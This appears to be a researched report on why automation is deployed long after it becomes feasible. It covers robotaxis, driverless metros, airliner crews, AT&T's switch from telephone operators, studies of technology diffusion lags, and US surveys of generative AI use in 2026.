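By May 2026, Waymo was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 US cities, ten times as many rides as two years earlier, according to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026). That is equivalent to doubling every seven months. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

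Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 around San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles.

The best public data on rides come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. Bloomberg's fleet estimates imply that each car made about 24 trips a day. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo was giving roughly 600,000 rides a week nationwide. Nearly half of its miles in California carried no passenger, so the cars add more traffic than the ride count suggests.

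China's largest service is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. The table uses the two companies' own figures, except for the estimate of Waymo's fleet. Apollo Go's figures are about a year older than Waymo's, so it may have narrowed the gap since then.

| | Waymo | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 14 (September 2026) | 22, some with staff aboard (October 2025) |
| Cars | At least 3,600 (September 2026) | Over 1,000 (May 2025) |
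| Rides per week | About 500,000 (May 2026) | Up to 250,000 (October 2025) |
| Distance without a driver | Over 100 million miles (October 2025) | About 87 million miles (October 2025) |

Unofficial estimates from 2025 put Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco at about a quarter, only two years after the regulator approved its service. But Waymo has fewer than a tenth as many cars in the whole US as Uber has drivers in London.

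### What a new city requires

Waymo's cars navigate using lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), radar, cameras and a detailed map. Opening in a new city involves roughly these steps.

1. **Map the streets.** Employees drive the cars by hand to record lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights.
2. **Test with a driver.** The car drives itself while an employee watches for local problems, such as unusual junctions or heavy snow.
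3. **Get permission.** Some US states ask for little more than insurance and registration. California requires separate permits from its motor vehicle department and its utilities commission.
4. **Set up depots.** The cars need somewhere to charge, and staff to clean and repair them.
5. **Arrange remote help.** If a car is unsure what to do, it can ask a person in a control centre, who suggests an answer but doesn't steer.
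6. **Remove the driver.** Employees usually ride first, then invited customers, then everyone.

Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. Transport for London (TfL), by contrast, expected to keep an employee on every driverless Tube train.

None of the six steps involves rebuilding a road or fitting anything like platform doors. By the braking formula used earlier for trains, a car travelling at 50 km/h and slowing at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, so its own sensors can detect obstacles far enough ahead. Driverless taxis also share the road with ordinary cars from the first day, without the control system that RATP needed to run driverless and driven trains together on line 1.

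Growth can therefore come in small steps, which the company pays for. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). This increased its coverage by about a sixth, based on the areas that Herger lists.

### Whether the cars crash less than people do

The first insurance comparison, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re in 2023, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers in the same areas. It had no injury claims, but human drivers would have had only about four over that distance, so the result was encouraging but not conclusive.

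The two companies repeated the comparison in 2024 with 25.3 million miles of driving. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers then compared crashes instead of claims in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

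Waymo was involved in all three studies, but US companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, so outsiders can check the counts. Human crash rates are harder to establish because many drivers never report minor crashes, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so a comparison with sober drivers in new cars would be a stricter test.

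Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower, which is more than four times the distance in the 2025 paper. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a queue of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. A count of all crashes includes that death, although an insurer would be very unlikely to hold Waymo liable for it.

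The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong for the cities and roads where they have driven. We can infer little from it about the safety of another company's cars, as customers' experience with Cruise, GM's robotaxi business, showed.

### The crash that ended Cruise's service

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The car braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

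Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise had not made clear to officials at first that the car had dragged the woman. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless operations nationwide.

Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi business. Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the service, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Waymo kept its permits and took many of the passengers. Because the regulator had punished one company's design and conduct, not driverless cars in general, a forecast for the industry still held even though the forecast for GM had failed.

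### Who pays when nobody was driving

British law used to assume that a driver was responsible for a car. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded that this assumption could not work once a car signalled its occupant to stop watching the road. "Humans either pay attention or they do not," it wrote (quoted in Lewis).

Parliament moved the responsibility in two stages. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays for an accident that an approved car causes while driving itself. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes companies answerable for the driving. One company, probably the developer or manufacturer, must ensure that the car keeps meeting the safety standard. If nobody sits in the driving seat, a licensed operator, which can be the same company, must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. Passengers have no responsibility for how the car behaves,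 according to the government's guidance for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). The government intends to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

California reached a similar position by defining who counts as a car's operator. If the driving seat is empty, the operator is legally whoever switched on the system. The manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Police used to have no driver to give a traffic ticket to, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice to the company instead.

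Liability has been less of an obstacle for taxi fleets than people feared. Waymo controls the software, maintenance and insurance, so it can estimate the risk and include it in fares. A carmaker that sells driverless cars to the public would have to accept liability for vehicles that other people maintain, perhaps for fifteen years.

### Who can refuse a permit

San Francisco's transport and fire officials opposed the August 2023 expansion of driverless taxis, complaining that stalled cars blocked buses and fire engines. They could not stop it because the state makes that decision in California.

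Opponents have had more success in New York, where state law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions fought the plan, and she withdrew it the next month for lack of support in the legislature. Waymo's cars were carrying passengers in ten other US cities at the time, so except perhaps in snow, technical limits did not keep them out of Buffalo or Albany.

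### London in 2026: paid rides, with a driver

In London, the city can veto driverless taxi services but does not make the final decision. The government said in June 2025 that it would bring forward small driverless services to spring 2026. That October, Waymo (2025) announced that it planned to offer driverless rides in London in 2026, and by January it was aiming for the third quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

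Paid rides did begin on 3 September, but with a licensed driver in every car. Kersley (2026) reports in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* that Uber and the British company Wayve put 12 cars on an app with 45,000 other drivers. TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the driver must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives.

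In Britain, a company needs no special permit to test self-driving vehicles with a driver. To carry passengers without a driver, it needs several approvals, which the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out.

1. **The car.** The Vehicle Certification Agency reviews the evidence that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, with nobody monitoring it.
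2. **Exemptions.** The car needs a special order to excuse it from rules it can't obey, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended. The government then adds it to a list of self-driving vehicles.
3. **The operator.** The company must prove that it can maintain the cars, insure them, protect them from hackers and respond to incidents. Its remote staff may advise the car but not drive it.
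4. **The city.** The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency asks TfL to consent to the service, and consults the police and other emergency services.
5. **The permit.** If TfL agrees, the agency decides whether to let the service start.

Lewis points out that "competent and careful" is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The American studies compare Waymo with the average driver. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also doubts that results from US cities will carry over to London's more complicated streets.

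Companies have been able to apply for the permit since 15 May. By early September, none had completed the first stage in London, according to Popa. In the Financial Times, anonymous sources blamed TfL for not publishing the guidelines it would use to decide. Kersley found the causes more complicated, listing infighting at TfL, technical problems and a political struggle at City Hall.

TfL has six weeks to reply to a formal request, and the law treats silence as consent, so TfL can't block a service just by doing nothing. The missing guidelines could still put companies off. Once a company applies, TfL can only say yes or no, a refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the law provides no specific right of appeal. A company might sensibly wait to learn the criteria before applying. But the vehicle approvals don't depend on TfL, so if a company has yet to obtain those, the missing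 guidelines can't be the only reason for its delay.

Private hire drivers told the Assembly's transport committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. They cannot veto approvals, and there is no sign that they have delayed one. The committee has asked for a fair transition for them and wants TfL to issue the permits itself and limit fleet sizes once the full law takes effect in 2027. In a June letter from the government's automated vehicles unit, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026) said there were no plans to change the division of responsibilities.

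Robotaxis in London still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). If the government lets TfL cap the fleets, a company could pass every safety test and still be barred from putting more than a few hundred cars on the road.

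## How much each cause explains: unions, liability, certification and infrastructure cost

Driverless taxis reached 14 US cities within six years of opening to the public, but the London Underground has had self-driving trains since 1968 and still has a driver in every cab. The table compares the main cases. Its starting point for the driverless metro is an airport shuttle at Dallas–Fort Worth, which ran from 1974 to 2005, according to Undark. The binding constraint in each row is a judgement, because most cases had several obstacles at once.

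| Automation | First demonstration | First regular service | Share today | Binding constraint | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New metro lines without drivers | 1974, airport shuttle | 1981, Kobe | About 30% of length added in 2021–2023 | In China, lack of a domestic supplier; in Paris, making many suppliers' equipment work together | A Chinese system in 2017; in Paris, still in place on four lines |
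| Old Paris metro lines without drivers | 1998, on the new line 14 | 2011, line 1 | 2 of 14 lines | Equipment with years of life left, then RATP's pace | Renewal falling due |
| London Underground without drivers | None on the deep lines | None | 0% | Cost of trains, signals and tunnels | Still in place |
| New York subway without conductors | Routine in other cities | Short trains and shuttles | A minority of trains | Union contract | Still in place |
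| Heavy freight without drivers | 1969, short coal line in Ohio | 2018, Rio Tinto | One long-distance network | Refitting and proving the trains; at other mines, doubtful returns | Rio Tinto's $940 million |
| Main-line passenger trains without drivers | 2026, with no passengers | None | 0% | Seeing obstacles far enough ahead | Still in place |
| Automatic landing | 1937 | 1965 in clear weather, 1969 in fog | About 1% of landings | Little benefit when pilots can see | Still in place |
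| Airliners without a flight engineer | Mid-1960s | Mid-1960s | Nearly all new airliners | Union opposition, then the life of old aircraft | A task force in 1981, then retirement of the aircraft |
| Airliners with one pilot during the cruise | Simulators only | None | 0% | Missing safety evidence | Still in place |
| Driverless taxis | By 2020 | 2020, Phoenix | Perhaps a quarter of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco in 2025, far less elsewhere | Technology, then permits and local testing | Better software, then state approval |

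### The same technology, with lags from two years to more than forty

Kobe opened a driverless railway in 1981, which showed other cities that the technology worked. Lille opened one two years later, Vancouver after four years, Paris after 17 (line 14) and Dubai after 28. Paris finished converting line 1 to driverless operation 31 years after Kobe's opening, and line 4 after 42. After 45 years, the London Underground still has no driverless line. The technology became feasible at the same time for all these cities, so feasibility can't explain why their timing differed.

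Even without London, whose deep tunnels may not yet suit unattended trains, the lags differ by up to 40 years. They differ by 25 years between two Paris lines that the same company runs.

The Boeing 737 is a stricter test because the airlines being compared flew the same aircraft. United kept a third person in the cockpit until 1981, although other airlines had flown the 737 with two pilots since the late 1960s.

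Technical feasibility sets the earliest date a system can be deployed. The carmakers that promised driverless cars by 2021 failed mainly because their cars did not work yet, which unions and regulators could not have changed. But once a system works, deployment can still take from two years to several decades.

### Comparisons that help separate the causes

Paris metro lines 4 and 14 have the same operator (RATP), national unions and liability law, yet line 4 still used some drivers until 25 years after line 14 opened without any. The main difference is that line 4 was already running, with old equipment that was usable for years more. It also had drivers to reassign, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of infrastructure from that of labour. On line 1, however, the engineering work continued for five years after RATP reached its agreement with the drivers.

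London and Paris both have strong unions, publicly owned metros, and decades of experience with trains that drive themselves while a driver sits in the cab, so unions are probably not the main reason London has moved more slowly. Automation made more financial sense in Paris, where RATP expected to recover the added cost of automating line 1 within ten years. TfL expected to recover only 20p of each pound it spent. Much of the difference comes from London's narrow tunnels, although TfL had also lost its government grant, and RATP had a growing network in which to place its drivers.

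Cost explains much less of the delay in New York, because smaller crews would save money. Washington's metro has one worker per train under the same federal labour law, so New York's union contract best explains why smaller crews have been delayed there for decades.

Whether one organisation pays all the costs and keeps all the gains seems to matter more than whether public money is involved. Rio Tinto, which automated its private railway in the Pilbara, does both, but on Europe's main lines the track owner and the train companies are often separate. Ashley Nunes, a transport researcher at MIT, told Undark that job losses are politically hard to accept when public money is involved. That would suggest private railways automate first, as Rio Tinto did, but its private neighbours BHP and Fortescue had no immediate plans to follow when its project was running late, and the public authorities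 in Paris and Dubai chose driverless metros.

In Paris, automation spread faster when it removed a task without removing a job. Trains that drove themselves with staff aboard spread to 90% of the network between 1966 and 1979, while RATP has converted only two existing lines to driverless operation since 1998. But driverless operation requires platform doors and much more equipment, so the threat to jobs is only one possible reason for its slower spread.

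The pattern is reversed in aviation, where the size of the saving predicted adoption better than the number of jobs at stake. Pilots seldom use automatic landing, although it threatened nobody's job. Nearly all new airliners have a two-person cockpit, which eliminated one of the three cockpit jobs but saved airlines a salary on every flight.

### Causes missing from the usual list

Unions, liability, certification and infrastructure cost leave out several causes that recur in these cases.

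Long-lived equipment, such as airliners built for a flight engineer, delays automation even when everyone wants it. Small savings also delay it, because they give an owner little reason to hurry. Automating American freight trains would save little, as would driverless Tube trains that still carried an attendant.

Integrating a machine with the systems around it also delays deployment. Paris line 18 had working trains for months before it could open, and Rio Tinto had to change the brakes on 13,000 wagons.

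Weak competition may explain some of RATP's slow pace, but its effect is harder to assess because competition can also discourage investment. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) cites research finding that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. This is probably because a plant with many rivals sells less cement over which to spread the cost of a kiln.

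### A ranking of the causes

Ordered by how often each cause seems to have set the date, the ranking is roughly this.

1. **Cost compared with savings at the site.** This covers infrastructure cost, small savings and equipment that is not yet worn out. It kept drivers on the London Underground, delayed the conversion of old lines in Paris, and limited the use of automatic landing.
2. **Unfinished engineering.** This held back driverless taxis until about 2020, accounts for most of Rio Tinto's three-year delay, and still keeps drivers on main lines.
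3. **Unions.** They determined the outcome in few cases, but the delays were long: 13 years at United and several decades in New York.
4. **Certification.** It usually took a few years at most, as it did for Rio Tinto's trains and for Waymo's taxis in San Francisco. Certification is the main obstacle to flying with one pilot, but there the regulator lacks evidence that the idea is safe, so feasibility itself is in doubt.
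5. **Liability.** Undark suggests that railway companies may keep drivers because without them the company would take the blame for any accident. None of these cases shows liability setting the date. It could still matter more than it appears to, since a company that never proposes a driverless service for fear of lawsuits leaves little evidence.

If the causes were ranked by length of delay, unions would be near the top. There are too few cases to give each cause a percentage, and the causes affect one another. On New York's automatic shuttle, for example, keeping a motorman to satisfy the union also eliminated the saving from automation.

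### Why AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators

Telephone switching is a test case outside transport. Early operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross studied AT&T partly because several common explanations for delay don't apply to it. The company had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment. It also had a strong reason to automate, since operators made up more than half its workforce in the 1920s. Newspapers reported the job losses at each conversion, and executives faced the operators' union at congressional hearings, but the conversions continued.

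Part of the early delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company did not start recommending automatic switching for large cities until 1917. Its engineers expected the change to reduce the need for operators there by 70–80%.

The rest of the business also depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, and helped callers who had the wrong number. Customers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, and they could not dial a name until AT&T assigned letters to the numbers on the dial. The company also needed new telephones, directories and ways of handling emergencies, and it had to teach the public to dial.

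Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why these connections matter. Let *a* be the saving from automating one task, and *b* the saving from using matching methods, all manual or all automatic, in tasks that depend on each other. The relative cost of serving a customer, before paying for the machines, is then:

- nothing automated: 1 − *b*
- only the central task automated: 1 − *a*
- everything automated: 1 − 2*a* − *b*

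Suppose *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.20. The company's cost starts at 0.80, rises to 0.85 if it automates only the central task, and falls to 0.50 if it automates everything. A machine can therefore do its task more cheaply than a person and still raise the company's total cost. Automating the central task alone would then not pay even if the machine were free.

After 1919, the size of each city largely determined when AT&T converted it to automatic switching. A network with *n* telephones has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 telephones and a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, and automation saved more.

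Feigenbaum and Gross used old newspapers and company records to date the first conversion in 688 cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least partly converted, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Cities where more young women had jobs were no more likely to convert, so a general shortage of workers does not explain the order in which cities converted.

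Some small independent companies were an exception and adopted Strowger's system early, especially in rural areas where it was hard to provide operators around the clock. Automation could therefore be worthwhile in a small town if it improved service, even when it saved little in wages.

AT&T was not unusually slow to replace its manual exchanges. Britain took from 1912 to 1976, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show whether competition would have sped up the replacement.

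### If "feasible" means profitable at a given site

One objection to the idea of a deployment lag is that automation should count as feasible only when it would be profitable at a particular site. AT&T's history supports this objection. The last exchange it converted was on Santa Catalina Island, which had only about 2,000 people, so that conversion may not have been late. By this definition, automating Paris line 1 became feasible only when its equipment wore out, and the London Underground has no lag because conversion has never been profitable there.

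The objection explains many of the cases, but not all. It does not fit the New York subway or United's 737s, where unions preserved jobs that other operators already did without. It does not easily fit China either, which probably kept drivers on new metro lines until its own industry could supply driverless equipment. American railways, by contrast, installed an unprofitable braking system because Congress required it.

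An analyst who infers that automation was unprofitable from the fact that nobody bought it is also reasoning in a circle, because no evidence could then count against the theory. A fair test requires a profit estimate written before the decision, like the one TfL produced in 2020.

Even a careful estimate of one cause's effect includes the effects of others. For example, if a union or a safety rule requires an attendant on every driverless Tube train, the delay will look purely economic in the accounts. The estimate also depends on whose gains and losses are counted, since conversion could lose money for TfL and still benefit London.

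The objection improves forecasts more than it rebuts the claim that technical feasibility poorly predicts deployment. The date when automation becomes profitable at a site predicts deployment there better than the date of the first demonstration. But a demonstration in Kobe revealed almost nothing about the local conditions that affect profitability elsewhere, such as the width of London's tunnels or the age of the signals in Paris.

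### Whether these cases are typical

The automation of trains and airliners is a well-known example because it has taken decades, so it is not a reliable guide to how quickly other technologies spread. Some spread much faster. Feigenbaum and Gross point to vaccines and antibiotics, which doctors could use without significantly changing how they worked, and to hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions.

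Larger samples also show long adoption lags on average. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

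These averages measure the lag until a technology first arrived in a country, not until it became common, so they are shorter than most deployment lags. Fink and colleagues estimated them by fitting a curve to the growth in each technology's use and working back to its probable arrival date. They kept only the 57% of results that were plausible and precise. The table gives a selection.

| Technology | Year counted as its invention | Average lag | Lag for the middle 80% of countries |
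|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 1 to 92 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 19 to 71 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 12 to 66 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 39 to 65 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 11 to 17 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | −1 to 4 years |

The negative lag for 4G is an error in the estimates, since no country adopted it before it existed.

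The lag for a given technology varies as widely across countries as it did for metros. Differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in the full sample, and differences between countries for 28%. These shares overlap, so together they account for 72%.

A forecaster who used the overall average lag for every technology and country would typically be off by about 35 years (the root-mean-square error). Knowing each technology's average lag would reduce the error to about 23 years, and also knowing which countries tend to be early or late would reduce it to about 19. These reductions are optimistic for a new technology, because nobody knows its average lag in advance. The 58% also doesn't measure how much feasibility explains, since a technology's average lag also reflects its price and the infrastructure it needs.

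However, a country's record with past technologies helps predict its adoption of new ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another, and that adoption varies about five times as much between countries as income per person does.

Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies seem to arrive faster, as did Fink and colleagues, but the latest figures exaggerate the trend. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, which leaves out 4G's years of development. Their data also end in 2023, so the longest lag they could record for 4G is 14 years, and any country that had not yet adopted it would be missing.

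A technology can reach a country sooner without spreading through it faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopted technologies, but falling behind in how widely they used them. In the newer data, developing countries use a typical technology about half as intensively as rich ones, although mobile networks are an exception.

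### Readiness levels and late projects

Technology readiness levels, NASA's nine-point scale, are better at predicting how late a project will be once it is funded. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual lengths of 28 NASA programmes. They gave each programme a single starting level, the cost-weighted average of its components' levels, rounded down.

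| Readiness level at the start | Average overrun | Actual length of a project planned to take five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

These averages are based on about six programmes per level, and individual programmes varied widely. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on time. At level 4, the worst overrun was around 200%, according to the curve Dubos and colleagues fitted to their data.

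*An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) examines how long 19 NASA aeronautical technologies took to mature. Up to technology readiness level 5, the remaining time to maturity had a standard deviation of more than ten years, so forecasts could easily be a decade out. At level 6 it fell to 5.6 years, but most of that drop comes from a single technology, the tiltrotor aircraft, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6.

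The evidence from defence is weaker. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has advised weapons programmes to use mature technology. Katz tested this advice in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* and found that following it affected delays but not cost changes. Katz found no evidence that the Defense Department's own, different guidance on maturity affected either. Kamp and Malalla (2019) also note in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* that a readiness level doesn't indicate how hard the next level will be to reach.

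Even a determined buyer can take a long time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the most expensive American weapons programmes and puts the average time to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. The Defense Department also has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology.

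All these studies concern organisations that had already decided to develop the technology and had the money to do so. Readiness levels can therefore help predict when a funded system will be finished. They are of little use for predicting how many other buyers will want it, which determined how quickly driverless metros spread after 1981.

### Technologies that nobody adopted

Most of these samples leave out failures. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that are now common in rich and poor countries. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that their sample includes only technologies that reached at least level 6, and Kamp and Malalla excluded cancelled programmes. A study designed this way would omit New York's automatic shuttle, which worked for two years and then disappeared.

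Leaving out failures makes adoption look more certain than it is. Half of the adoption lags in Fink and colleagues' sample were 36 years or less. If, for illustration, only 60% of feasible technologies ever reached a given country, the chance of a new one arriving within 36 years would be 30%, not 50%. The true share that ever arrives could be much higher or lower than 60%, and a sample of only successes can't be used to estimate it.

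## Forecasting when AI will be put to work

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, is already used too widely to end up as a technology that nobody adopted. The share of US workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But the workers who use it still do most of their work without it.

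### How much work AI does in 2026

The Federal Reserve (2026) lists three main sources of US figures: the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses, the quarterly Real-Time Population Survey of individuals, and the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. The table uses the first two, as reported by Equitable Growth, FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

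| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% | May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| Work hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
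| Work hours it saved | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

Of these measures, the share of work hours in which AI helped is the closest to a stock share, because its denominator is all the work done. It is approximate because it relies on workers' own estimates. If users work average hours, those who used AI in a given week had its help for about 16% of their work time, or about six hours of a 40-hour week, and saved about two hours.

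Even 6.3% overstates automation, because a person was working during all those hours. Most AI at work is like a GoA2 train, which drives itself with a driver in the cab. Two-thirds of the firms using AI rely on it only to assist with tasks, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

The share of work hours that AI helps with rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months. It will reach half in about 2061 if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, or in about 2034 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. The data cover too short a period to show which projection is right.

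Firms' own plans have been a good guide to AI use a few months ahead. Around the end of 2025, 18% of firms were using AI, and the Census paper reported that the share should reach 22% within six months. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share at 19.8% in early May. It was 24.6% by October, so it probably passed 22% in July, about when firms had expected.

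Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Census data that by October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50. Adopters also tend to use it narrowly. According to the Census paper, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

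Changes in the Census questionnaire make longer trends hard to interpret. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. Among the largest firms, reported use rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, probably mostly because of the new wording. Since 19 October 2026, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order, and this change may affect the answers again.

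Surveys outside the Census often give much higher rates because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations used AI regularly, but over a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of its US business customers were paying for an AI product in September 2026, but this doesn't measure how much work the software does.

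Surveys of workers also give conflicting results. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study involving Gallup in which only 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites one survey in which use at work fell, although it rose in two others. It also finds that only a quarter of users, at work or at home, use AI every day.

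### Few effects on employment so far

When the Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed how many people they employed over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). About a fifth of firms were using AI, and only about a tenth of those said it had taken over a task that an employee used to do, which is roughly 2% of all firms.

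*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia around the end of 2025. Some 69% of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives still expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US employees asked the same questions expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

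These executives will make many of the decisions, so their forecast deserves some weight. But they made it before most of the technical progress of 2026, and a typical respondent used AI for only an hour and a half a week.

Job cuts may come from broader changes to a firm than giving its staff a chatbot. In the Census paper, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report cuts. Once the researchers accounted for both, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to cuts. This is only a correlation, but it fits AT&T's experience with telephone exchanges, where automating one task saved little until the company changed the tasks around it.

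### Freelance projects and call centres

AI's ability to do paid work has risen much faster than these figures. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

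A forecaster might measure deployment by looking at call centres, where companies have been using chatbots for several years. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

The researchers chose the projects behind the first figure, and no client depended on the results, so the figure doesn't show that AI can take over 41.3% of freelance work. It is even weaker evidence about call centre work. Call centre staff have to deal with live customers, look up accounts and sometimes decide whether to refund money, and the freelance projects don't test those tasks.

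The 5.3% fall in employment also doesn't measure the share of calls that AI now handles. Employers may have cut staff because customers moved to websites or because business was poor. Or they may be automating more than 5.3% of calls. If, for illustration, enquiries grew by 10% while employment fell by 5.3%, there would be 16% more enquiries per remaining worker, and software might be answering many of them.

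Capability can also rise a long way before anyone has a reason to use it. Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $500 for a project, or have an agent try first for $10, spend $100 checking its work, and hire the freelancer only if the agent fails (all illustrative):

expected cost = $10 + $100 + (1 − success rate) × $500

At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first costs about $598, so the client hires the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs about $404, which saves the client 19%. The two options cost the same at 22%. If the agent improved from 2.5% to 21%, the client would therefore still not use it, but a few more points would change that decision.

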